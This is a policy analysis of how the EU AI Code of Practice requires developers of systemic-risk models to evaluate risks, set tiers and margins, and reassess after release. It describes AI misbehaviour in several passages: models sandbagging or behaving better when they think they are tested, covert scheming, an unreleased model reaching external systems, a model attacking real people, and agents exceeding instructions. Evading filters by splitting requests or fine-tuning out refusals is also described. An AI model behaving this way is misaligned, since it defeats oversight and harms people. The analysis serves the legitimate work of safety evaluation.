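The reply is convincing for biological weapons, because nearly everyone agrees on what the harm is and the open questions are mostly technical. It is less convincing for discrimination and elections, where companies first have to decide what counts as harm and how much of it matters. The Commission could narrow that discretion without changing the Act by issuing guidelines on whether "specific to" includes risks that advanced models worsen but do not create.

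## How a risk is evaluated and judged acceptable without a fixed use

Commitments 3 and 4 of the European Commission's Safety and Security chapter set out how a developer must evaluate a systemic risk it has identified, such as cyber offence, and decide whether it is acceptable. The developer gathers general information about the risk, tests its model, works out the routes to harm and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It then compares the result with limits it has set beforehand, and may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.

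The developer has no stated use to plan its tests around, so it works from scenarios. In one, five amateur criminals use the developer's model to attack a hospital and then 200 other hospitals.

### Information that does not come from the model

The developer needs to know a lot about this attack besides how its model behaves, including how quickly hospitals install security updates, what past attacks cost, and whether the criminals could get the same help from a free model. Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather such information as thoroughly as the risk warrants. Suitable methods include literature reviews, incident databases, forecasts, expert interviews and analyses of what other models on the market can do.

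The findings affect what the developer tests. If most attacks on hospitals start with a stolen password, a developer that tests only whether its model can find software flaws will miss the more common route. The findings also provide a baseline, because a model adds little to the risk if it helps an attacker no more than a search engine would.

### Testing against attackers and their tools

Appendix 3 of the chapter sets two testing requirements in place of a stated use. The developer's testers must be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the attackers in the scenario, and they must test it in the setting where people are likely to use it, with equivalent tools and scaffolding (software around a model that lets it plan, run programs and try again).

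The developer can infer the likely setting from the products it plans or is considering. It must also look at how others use similar models, if it knows of such uses and cannot exclude them for its own model. For example, if security firms connect a rival's model to network scanners, the developer may have to test its own model with a scanner even though it sells only a plain chatbot.

In the Code, "elicitation" means bringing out everything a model can do. Testers can write better prompts, give the model more computing time per answer, add tools or fine-tune it. If the attackers in a scenario are five amateurs, testers may need only a paid account and some tricks from public forums to match them. Matching a well-funded group takes far more skill and computing power.

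A test can also easily make a dangerous model look harmless if testers make fewer attempts than attackers would. Suppose the model finds a usable flaw in 5% of attempts. Testers who try 20 times have a 36% chance of never seeing it succeed, while criminals who try 50 times have a 92% chance of at least one success.

Unlike the job-screening vendor, a model developer cannot make its tests easier by declaring a narrower purpose, because the tests depend on who might attack and which tools are in use. The developer can still make them easier by choosing undemanding scenarios.

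The tests must also cover the developer's safeguards, and the more the developer's conclusion relies on them, the more thorough those tests must be. If the developer argues that its filters would stop the criminals, its testers must try to defeat the filters, for example by splitting the attack into harmless-looking requests or by fine-tuning the model until it no longer refuses. The testers also need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards so that they can measure its underlying capability.

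### Underperformance and surprises

An AI model may detect that it is being tested and underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Appendix 3 requires state-of-the-art techniques to minimise this risk. One option is to fine-tune the model on the task, which may reveal an ability that ordinary prompts don't. Testers should also have access, where appropriate, to the model's internal activations and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

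Neither method is fully reliable. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) cites research that AI agents can appear to follow instructions when they expect monitoring and behave differently otherwise. It also cites evidence that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. A low score on a hacking test is therefore weaker evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous.

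Measure 3.2 also requires open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour instead of working through a fixed list of tasks. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that shows why. The AI developer Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office vending machine for about a month. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock competently, but it repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. It also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, which a standard set of questions would probably not have covered.

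All these tests must meet three scientific standards. Internal validity means the results are accurate within the test, which requires tasks the model did not see in training and enough runs. External validity means the results are a reasonable guide to behaviour outside the test. For example, a practice network with no defenders is easier to attack than most hospital networks, so the developer should document such differences. Reproducibility means another team could get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

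### Time, staff and outside evaluators

Appendix 3 requires a testing team that combines technical skill with knowledge of the risk, such as three years of relevant work or a doctorate in the field. The team needs adequate computing power and engineering support, partly because a software bug or an unnoticed refusal can make a model look less capable than it is. As a guide, the appendix gives at least 20 business days of testing for most risks and methods, but a developer with a good reason could use less.

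Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already found safe or the developer cannot find anyone qualified. The developer must start looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, not counting the time for testing. If it finds nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Evaluators must not depend on the developer financially or operationally, and the developer may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission.

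Independence is harder to maintain in publication. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says that OpenAI gave outside evaluators early versions of GPT-5 Thinking and the final release candidates. The evaluators' confidentiality agreements required them to get OpenAI's approval before publishing findings from before the release. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, published its full report, and OpenAI published its own summary of an evaluator's main findings after letting the evaluator check the facts. Evaluators could publish freely only on tests they ran independently on the released model.

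OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of the Framework it maintains under the Code, says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", including independent evaluators. Appendix 3 of the Code requires outside evaluation unless an exception applies, so the published wording commits the company to less than the Code does. The unredacted version that goes to the AI Office may contain a firmer commitment.

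### From test results to an estimate of harm

Test scores do not show how much harm a model would cause. Under Measure 3.3, the developer must connect the scores to its scenarios by modelling the steps that lead to harm. Under Measure 3.4, it must estimate how probable and severe that harm is.

Suppose the developer divides the hospital attack into three steps and estimates each from its tests and research:

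- The model finds a usable flaw in the hospitals' software: 40%.
- The criminals get past the model's safeguards: 10%.
- They exploit the flaw across the 200 hospitals before anyone fixes it: 25%.

Multiplying these gives each group a 1% chance of success. If 20 such groups try independently in a year, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. At €2 million in damage per hospital, a successful attack would cost €400 million. The developer could report this as a range of probabilities and costs, or describe the probability as "unlikely" and the impact as "high", since the Code accepts estimates in words.

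The calculation is useful mainly because it shows that the estimate depends most on the assumption that the groups are independent. They are not really independent, because a group that finds a way past the safeguards can tell the others. Each group's chance then rises to 10%, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 18% to 88%. A developer that wrote only "unlikely" could easily overlook how much its estimate depends on this assumption. The developer should also consider how many of these attacks would have succeeded without its model.

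### Risk tiers

The developer must define risk tiers for each of the four specified systemic risks. Measure 4.1 requires these tiers to be measurable and based on model capabilities, and to include at least one that the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, the developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

OpenAI (2026) published its framework on 28 May to comply with the Code and a Californian law. The framework has three tiers for cyber offence. The last column below shows how they apply to the hospital scenario.

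| Tier | What the model can do | In the hospital scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give help comparable to public sources, or material technical help with known methods of attack | It explains a published flaw and how others have exploited it |
| 2 | Give small organisations substantial help by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | The five criminals can attack all 200 hospitals without hiring experts |
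| 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out novel attacks when given only a broad goal | The criminals type one instruction and the model does the rest |

Terms such as "substantial" and "reasonably well-defended" are hard to measure, so OpenAI sets performance levels in advance on tests that stand in for each tier. Some of these tests can show that a model has not reached a tier but cannot confirm that it has. OpenAI therefore also consults experts and makes what it calls a "holistic judgment".

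METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, contains a more precise tier. A model reaches it if it can solve, with 50% reliability, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Two laboratories testing the same model against this definition could expect similar results. But a hacking challenge has no security staff who might notice the intruder, so the result is a less direct guide to what would happen in a hospital. A good framework would probably need both OpenAI's description of the danger and a figure like METR's.

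A developer may still release a model that reaches a higher risk tier, but it needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, one of the company's safety policies, has two capability levels, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not release a "High" model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It also requires such safeguards while a "Critical" model is being developed, even if it does not plan to release the model.

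OpenAI's newer framework is weakest on harmful manipulation. OpenAI sets no tiers for that risk, calls its approach exploratory, and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. That may be true of influence campaigns, whose effect depends on how many accounts someone runs and who reads them. But the Code requires measurable tiers for manipulation because it is one of the four specified risks, and the public version of the framework does not meet that requirement.

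### The safety margin

Measure 4.1 also requires the developer to keep a safety margin for capabilities that the tests missed, capability gains after the assessment, and safeguards that attackers may get around. The Code has no formula for setting this margin. A developer using METR's tier might, for example, apply the stronger safeguards once its model can solve four-hour challenges, which is half the tier's limit.

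OpenAI treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, and assumes that the model has crossed a threshold if it cannot rule this out. In August 2026, it applied this approach to Astra, then unreleased. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), preliminary test results were strong enough that the company could not rule out "Critical" capability, which it defines in nearly the same words as Tier 3. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring the model's chain of thought during training and testing.

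This is a sensible use of a margin, because waiting for proof that a model can break into critical systems would mean waiting until it had done so. But if Astra counts as a Tier 3 model, it has reached every cyber tier in OpenAI's table, and under the Code the company needs to add one that the model has not reached.

Testing for dangerous capabilities carries risks of its own. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported later that month that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. The company tightened its controls, began rewriting its safety rules and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Appendix 3 covers part of this problem by requiring developers that give testers deeper access to a model to consider the security risks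 and guard against them.

### How much risk is acceptable

The Code does not set a maximum level of risk. Each signatory writes its own criteria and must justify why those criteria keep each systemic risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. Two developers could both estimate an 18% chance of a hospital attack causing €400 million in losses, and one could release its model while the other held it back. OpenAI's definition of systemic risk mentions incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. These figures are only examples, but the hospital attack would fall well below the $1 billion figure.

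If the risk is not acceptable, or soon won't be, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to act before going any further. The developer may have to restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and then identify, analyse and judge the risks again.

*How the EU and UK Can Learn from Anthropic's Mythos* (Tech Policy Press) criticises the Act for requiring a conformity assessment for AI used in employment but not for a systemic-risk model before it goes on sale. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a vendor of job-screening AI carries out its own assessment and, like the model developer, judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. But the vendor must meet legal requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight, whereas the model developer largely sets its own standard.

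### Who in the company is responsible

Developers have a strong commercial interest in finding their own models safe, so Commitment 8 requires them to divide responsibility for systemic risk. A signatory will normally meet this requirement if it assigns four roles:

- Oversight goes to a committee of the supervisory board or another suitable independent body.
- Ownership of the risks goes to executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research or product.
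- Support and monitoring go to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development.
- Assurance goes to someone such as the head of internal audit, who reports to the board on whether the process works.

The executives who want to release a model are thus responsible for its risks, and a colleague without that interest checks their work but has no veto under the Code. The Code requires management to provide enough staff, money, information and computing power for the work, and lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

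At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, recommends which safeguards a model needs. The board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that is legally the provider in the EU, oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI's framework does not specify whether that board could stop a release that the American parent company wanted.

### The Model Report

The developer sets out its case in a Model Report to the AI Office. Under Measure 7.2, the report must explain in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margin, and how the developer decided to proceed. It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would no longer hold.

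In the hospital scenario, the developer might argue that although its model has reached Tier 2, filters catch nearly all attempts to attack real systems and only vetted security firms can use the unfiltered version. This argument would fail if someone published a reliable way past the filters, if a vetted firm leaked its access, or if a new tool let the model scan networks by itself. Writing these conditions down in advance makes it harder for the developer to dismiss them later.

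The developer states the model's expected use in the report as an assumption. It describes how people have used the model, how it expects them to use the model, and what is uncertain about how customers will build the model into their systems. If these assumptions are wrong, the developer's justification may fail and it may have to repeat the assessment.

The AI Office also receives evidence to check the argument. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to the risks and explain how the testers scored them and drew out the model's abilities. It must compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk from the fully elicited model. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. These can show, for example, that a model failed a hacking test only because it refused to try. The report must also include reports by outside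 evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows.

Measure 7.4 requires a developer that used no outside evaluator to explain why it was exempt. Measure 7.5 covers developments that could affect how other models should be assessed, such as a training method that makes a model's reasoning harder for people to read.

The public sees much less. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive details. OpenAI says it publishes details of its assessments in system cards, the documents that accompany its new models, or in other reporting at launch. Its August notice about Astra came before release and was not such a summary. The notice gave the company's conclusion and showed that it was worried, but included no test scores or estimate of harm, so outsiders could not check whether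 OpenAI was worried enough.

### Intended behaviour instead of intended use

The developer must also state in the Model Report how it intends the model to operate. This specification covers the principles the model should follow, how the model should prioritize principles and instructions when they conflict, the topics on which it should refuse requests, and the system prompt, which contains instructions the model receives before a user types anything.

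This is the closest thing in the Code to an intended purpose, but it concerns the model's behaviour rather than its use. A rule such as "Never help anyone break into a computer they don't own" applies whether the user works for a hospital, a bank or a school. The developer can set such a rule without knowing who its customers are, and can test whether the model follows it.

The Code does not specify how detailed the rules must be. *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (Chan, 2026) argues that the rules are meant to help the AI Office judge whether a developer's safeguards fit the risks, so they need to include every detail that could significantly affect those risks. For instance, a rule against helping people obtain chemical weapons does not settle whether the model may explain how such weapons work. That information could help an attacker, but also a student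 or a doctor.

Conflicts between rules raise the same question. Chan counts more than 30 principles in OpenAI's specification, and even 30 principles form 435 pairs. Explaining how the model should handle every pair would be an enormous task, so Chan would require developers to cover only conflicts that could significantly affect systemic risk. Examples include conflicts between honesty and withholding dangerous information, and between a user's instructions and contradictory ones hidden in a web page.

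One model can also run with different system prompts. The chat version of xAI's Grok 4 had an instruction to stay non-partisan on certain political questions, but the API version did not. Chan concludes that developers must submit the prompts for all their own products that use the model, but generally not those their customers write. This seems right, because such an instruction could reduce the risk of manipulation in a product that has it but not in one that lacks it.

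If a developer leaves something out, Chan suggests looking at its advertising. A company that promotes its model's ability to work alone for hours presumably has intentions about how independently the model should act. The Act similarly uses advertising to establish an AI system's intended purpose.

### Whether the available tests are good enough

All of this depends on tests that measure the right things, and the best-known public tests mostly do not. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in total. They chose the benchmarks after reviewing which tests OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google reported using, and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each question by which of the Code's capabilities and propensities it tested.

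Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions to check the model's labels. Agreement between the model and the experts was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the full results, one question could count towards several categories.

| Capability or propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (make up facts) | 104,640 |
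| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Operating autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automating AI research | 0 |

Even the large question counts overstate how well the benchmarks cover these risks. Most of the questions on hallucination come from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, because the study counts a wrong answer as a made-up fact. A single benchmark, BBQ, supplies over 96% of the questions on bias. The study links 88% of all questions to harmful manipulation, but only because it includes hallucination and bias under that heading. Only 642 questions, about 0.3% of the total, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

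The choice of benchmarks explains part of the gap. Prandi and colleagues left out coding tests, which are relevant to hacking. They also left out the biosecurity benchmark SecureBio, although their review found that OpenAI and Anthropic used it. They acknowledge that developers also commission confidential tests from organisations such as METR. Their taxonomy has 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, compared with 14 and 10 in the final Code, but this hardly affects the result.

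The study therefore shows that a developer cannot satisfy the Code with popular public benchmarks alone, but it does not show that developers fail to test for dangerous capabilities. This is consistent with the Code, which lists benchmarks alongside methods such as adversarial testing, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people. For loss of control in particular, developers have to build many of the tests themselves. That makes it hard for the AI Office to compare results across companies, and makes the samples in the Model Report more important.

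AI agents pursue a goal through long sequences of actions. Gardhouse and colleagues find the Code's approach comparatively comprehensive for such systems because it combines scenarios, realistic tools, outside testing and repeated assessment. For example, a developer could have an agent manage customer requests over an extended period and watch whether it starts taking unintended actions.

But outside evaluations happen only at intervals, so they can miss misuse that develops slowly. The vending-machine experiment, which covered one agent doing one job, took about as long as the 20 business days the Code suggests for testing. Results from one setting can also be a poor guide to another, even when the task is the same. When Anthropic later repeated the experiment with better models and oversight, the agent did well in the company's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system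 lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

Gardhouse and colleagues are also concerned that many safeguards check one request at a time. Such a safeguard would let through every request in the hospital attack. The Code allows developers to monitor patterns across requests and requires them to test their safeguards against determined attackers, but it gives little guidance on how to stop harm that builds up over many steps. The developer therefore has to design both the safeguard and the test of whether it works. If its testers make the same mistake as its engineers, the developer will describe the risk as acceptable in its Model Report.

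## What triggers a new evaluation after a model is on the market

A Model Report explains why the developer considered a model's systemic risks acceptable at the time of writing. A few months later, the developer may have trained the model further, customers may be using it in unexpected ways, and researchers may have found faults in the original tests. The model has no declared purpose to compare these changes with, so under the Code the need for a new evaluation depends on whether the developer's reasons for accepting the risks still hold.

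Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them with tools "reflecting the state of the art", but it sets no timetable. Tests that met this standard in 2025 may no longer do so in 2027. The duty to assess systemic risks also covers a model's use, so it continues after release, as Recital 114 states explicitly. Recital 115 extends protection against cyberattacks to the model's whole life, if appropriate.

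None of these texts lists the events that require new tests. The Code lists these events for its signatories, while other providers must show in another way that they comply with Article 55. According to Mätzler, the AI Office's first information requests included extra questions about Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models.

### One model from pre-training to retirement

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run that builds its general capabilities. It includes everything the provider, or anyone acting on the provider's behalf, later does to the model, before or after release. The Commission defined the lifecycle this broadly because developers constantly compress models, merge their weights and distil them, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

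A developer that releases version 1.1 in spring and version 1.2 in summer therefore has one model and one continuing duty to assess it. For version 1.2, the Code lets the developer reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. It is less clear whether distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one, produces a new model. The small model may have had a large pre-training run of its own, which would suggest that it is new, but the guidelines do not settle the point.

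In the Code, "model" generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the most widely used, and those with few or no safeguards. A change to an unfiltered version available only to vetted security firms may therefore require a new assessment, even if the public chatbot stays the same.

### Light tests, full assessments and Framework reviews

The European Commission's Safety and Security chapter has three layers of checks, which differ in depth and in what sets them off.

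| Check | When | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter evaluations (Measure 1.2) | At trigger points the developer has set | Runs quick tests, often automated |
| Full assessment (Measures 1.2 and 7.6) | Before release, when the justification no longer holds, and at least every six months for the most capable models | Identifies, analyses and judges the risks again, and updates the Model Report |
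| Framework review (Measure 1.3) | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is a reason | Checks whether its procedures are good enough and whether it has followed them |

The developer can base the trigger points for lighter evaluations on time, training compute, stages of development, user access, inference compute (the computing power a model uses to answer) or affordances. It must describe and justify them in its Framework. For example, it might run 200 automated hacking tasks every month and whenever it gives the model a new tool. If the share of tasks solved jumped from 20% to 35%, the developer would have good reason to test more broadly or start a full assessment. The jump would not prove that the model had become dangerous, because these tests do not have to meet the scientific standards of Appendix 3.

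The Framework review covers the developer's methods rather than a single model. The developer checks whether its procedures suit its current models and those it expects to have over the next 12 months. It also records every failure to follow the Framework, gives the reasons, and plans a remedy if the failure could happen again. The review happens early if, for instance, the developer is about to change how it builds models in a way that could make their risks unacceptable. Incidents can also make a Framework out of date. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI decided to rewrite its safety rules after one of its unreleased models had accessed external systems.

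### Changes to the model and its use

Under Measure 7.6, a developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the risks. The measure gives a non-exhaustive list of five such grounds.

The simplest trigger is a condition in the developer's own report being met. Suppose the developer writes in its report on the hospital scenario that the justification fails if anyone publishes a method that gets more than one in ten attack requests past the filters. If a researcher then publishes a prompt that gets six in ten past them, the developer has to update its report. But because the developer writes the conditions itself, it has a reason to word them loosely. If it had written only "a significant decline in filter performance", it could have argued more easily that the condition hadn't been met.

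The second example is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances. A developer can cause such a change without changing the model's weights. Suppose the model finds a usable flaw in 5% of attempts, and the developer raises this to 12% by letting it spend longer on each answer. A criminal who tries 20 times would then have a 92% chance of at least one success, up from 64%. Further training can also change what a model tends to do. A model trained to give up less easily on difficult tasks may also give up less easily when it meets a security barrier.

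Read literally, this ground would also cover a change that makes the model safer, such as removing a dangerous tool, so developers would have to repeat a full assessment before withdrawing the tool. The general test in Measure 7.6 avoids this result, because a restriction does not normally undermine the case that the risks are acceptable.

The third ground is a change in use. This comes closest to a change of intended purpose, though the developer need not have chosen or approved the new use. If the developer expected customers to use the model for drafting and coding, and many of them now let it run their servers unattended, the developer's assumptions about oversight no longer hold. Wider use can also matter. A developer that found the impact of biased hiring too small to be systemic when ten job-screening vendors used its model might have to reconsider once 200 do.

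The developer's own use of the model counts too, because the Code's definition of use covers use by the signatory or anyone else. If a company starts relying on its model to monitor or evaluate other models, any hidden fault in that model could cause harm in a new way.

### Incidents involving other companies' models

The fourth ground is a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. In a near miss, a serious incident could have happened but did not. A similar model, which may be a competitor's, is one that the developer can assume, from the information it has, to be materially similar in capabilities, propensities and affordances.

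Measure 7.6 does not require the incident or near miss to be material, whereas the matching example for Framework reviews covers only events that probably indicate unacceptable risks. Read on its own, Measure 7.6 would require every developer of a similar model to repeat its assessment after one company's near miss. The general test again supports a narrower reading, in which the event must also cast real doubt on the developer's own justification.

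Evidence about how models behave is harder for a competitor to dismiss than a stolen password, which reveals little about any other company's model. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that simulated versions of the test produced similar results in models from other providers. A provider whose model was among them would need a good explanation for leaving its Model Report unchanged.

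### Tests that no longer predict behaviour

The fifth ground is new knowledge about the model or how to test it. Research may show that the original tests are a poor guide to behaviour outside the test, or better test methods may have become available. If someone finds a prompting technique that doubles models' success at hacking tasks, a developer may have to test again even though its model, customers and safeguards have not changed.

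Recent work on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is in a test, raises this question for nearly every provider. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 records of tests from 333 records of real conversations and coding sessions. They scored each model by how reliably it rated tests as more test-like than real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

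Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked. A model with that ability may not consider the question unprompted, or may behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The results also depended on which model had produced the real conversations. This accounted for about 11% of the variation in the models' ratings of those conversations and could change which model ranked highest. Li and colleagues corrected for part of this effect.

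Evidence on behaviour casts more doubt on the validity of safety tests. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites experiments by OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research in which a model showed more covert behaviour when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less when they inserted the thought that it was being tested. A model may therefore behave better during testing than after deployment.

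Anthropic looks for the same effect inside its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) reports the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. The range for three earlier models was 32% to 36%. The blogger complains that Anthropic did little to estimate how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

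This is a fair complaint, because the effect can go in either direction. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. A developer that dismisses bad behaviour in a test because the model "knew it was a test" may be making a mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway.

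These studies probably do not oblige every developer to update its Model Report. Developers already knew about the problem, and the Code requires them to minimise deception in tests and to allow a safety margin for flawed tests. A developer that did both has accounted for at least part of the problem. The case for an update is much stronger if the developer relied on its model's good conduct in obvious tests and new research shows that the model behaves differently in disguised tests.

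The kind of awareness also matters, because a model that recognises multiple-choice questions should concern its developer less than one that hides what it would do unobserved. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports eight experiments on 37 open models and examines separately whether models detect tests, whether detection changes their safety behaviour, and whether they are only reacting to the format of the questions.

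### How quickly the developer must act

If the developer deliberately makes a material change, it must complete the full assessment and update the report before offering the changed model on the market. In all other cases, it should finish the update within a "reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of the problem. The Code doesn't give a number of days, but at the pace Appendix 3 suggests, new tests may take about a month.

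A developer must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among its most capable on the market. This requires a full assessment, but the developer can again reuse the parts that are still sound. There are three exceptions:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The developer will release a more capable model in less than a month.
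- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk the developer has identified.

The first exception is narrower than it looks because it omits the word "materially". A developer that has released ten small updates, none large enough to require a new assessment, still owes a report after six months if those updates have changed the model's capabilities. This resembles the periodic check that CERRE suggested for small changes to high-risk systems. The rule is weaker for models that are no longer among a developer's most capable, even if millions of people still use them.

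Once the company has approved an updated report internally, it has five business days to give the AI Office access. The company can take up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it immediately sends an interim report. The interim report must contain the justification for accepting the risks, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and any wider developments that matter for assessing risk. The extra time applies to sending the report, so it doesn't allow the company to release a deliberate change before finishing the assessment.

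### Similarly safe or safer models

Developers often release cheaper or smaller versions of a model they have already assessed. Testing each one from scratch would add little, so Appendix 2 lets a developer compare the new version with a "safe reference model". The developer compares single versions, one risk at a time.

The reference model must have gone through a full assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference model without such an assessment. In both cases, the developer must have enough information about the reference model and no other reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable.

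The new model qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way for the risk to materialise.
- The model scores no higher than the reference on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

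Suppose the reference model solves 41% of a set of hacking tasks and answers 49% of a set of questions on dangerous biology. A cheaper version scores 38% on the hacking tasks and 54% on the biology questions, and does no better than the reference on general ability. If the cheaper version meets the other conditions, the developer can treat it as similarly safe for cyber offence and skip outside evaluation of that risk. The developer cannot do the same for biological weapons unless it can show that the higher score does not materially increase the risk. The cheaper version also does not qualify for the exception from six-monthly reports, because that exception requires the model to be similarly safe for every identified risk.

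Accepting older models without an assessment is lenient, but this matters less as models improve, because a 2027 model that is no more capable than one from early 2025 is unlikely to be a developer's most dangerous product. The greater weakness is that the comparison relies on quick benchmarks, which can miss differences in how two equally capable models behave, so the developer must allow a wide enough margin for uncertainty.

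A reference model can lose its status, for example if new evidence suggests that its risks are unacceptable. The developer then has six months to find another reference for the models that depended on it, or to do all the work it had skipped for them. That is a long time if those models have the same flaw. But the Code's definition of a similar model expressly includes both reference models and the models compared with them. An incident involving the reference model is therefore also a ground for updating the reports on the others, within a reasonable time rather than six months.

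### A worked timeline

The following timeline is for an invented model that can run tasks without supervision. Its developer has signed the Code.

| Date | What happens | What the Code requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The developer releases the model and gives the AI Office its Model Report. | Next report by 1 September; Framework review by 1 March 2028 |
| 7 June to 2 July | It tests the model with a network scanner that it plans to add. | Full assessment before the tool goes on the market |
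| 5 July | Its managers approve the updated report. | Access for the AI Office by 12 July |
| 6 July | It releases the scanner. | Next six-monthly report by 12 January 2028, if it sent the last one on 12 July |
| 16 September | It learns that a customer's AI agent left a practice network and reached a hospital's live system. A technician cut the connection in time. | Reassessment within a reasonable time after a near miss |
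| 20 September to 15 October | It repeats its tests for cyber offence and loss of control. | It may reuse sound results for other risks |
| 22 October | Its managers approve another update. | Access for the AI Office by 29 October |
| 6 December | A study reports that the model exceeds its instructions in 6% of tests disguised as ordinary work. The developer's own tests had found 1%. | Reassessment, because the old tests may not predict real behaviour |
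| 10 January to 4 February 2028 | The developer runs disguised tests and also gets 6%. | It must judge the risk again |
| 7 February | It finds the risk unacceptable and blocks unsupervised use. | Further safeguards and another round of assessment before it lifts the restriction |
| 1 March 2028 | The yearly Framework review is due. | An earlier review if the same weakness affects its procedures |

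The developer decided when to release the scanner, so it could finish the assessment first. Even so, the scanner could be on the market for six days before the AI Office saw the updated report. The near miss and the study came from outside the developer's organization, and customers kept using the model while the developer investigated. The developer took 36 days to update its report after learning of the near miss, and 63 days to restrict the model after the study.

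The October assessment missed the fault that the study found in December. The developer had repeated its tests after the near miss, but they were still recognisable as tests. The developer would have done better to ask first whether the old tests could have predicted the near miss. If it uses the same kind of test for all its models, it should also bring its March Framework review forward.

### How a high-risk system differs

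Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a systemic-risk model to a jet engine that can go into many kinds of craft. The comparison helps explain why the two need reassessment at different times. An engine's safety depends partly on what others build around it, so its maker has to watch for changes that others make.

The job-screening vendor needs a new conformity assessment only after a substantial modification, which does not include changes it planned for in the initial assessment. A model developer must also describe in its Model Report how it intends to develop the model over the next six months, but it must still carry out a full assessment before releasing any planned change that is material.

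Outside events also affect the vendor and the model developer differently. If a competitor's screening product nearly causes a scandal, or a study finds that the vendor's test CVs understate bias, the vendor should take this into account in its continuing risk management. It doesn't need a new conformity assessment, because neither event modifies its system. For the model developer, equivalent events can be grounds for a new full assessment.

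When a model is updated, the developer may have to examine whether the new version creates systemic risks, and the vendor may have to examine whether its product still ranks applicants accurately and fairly. The vendor cannot rely on the developer's updated Model Report for this, because the report goes to the AI Office and need not cover recruitment.

### Who decides what is material

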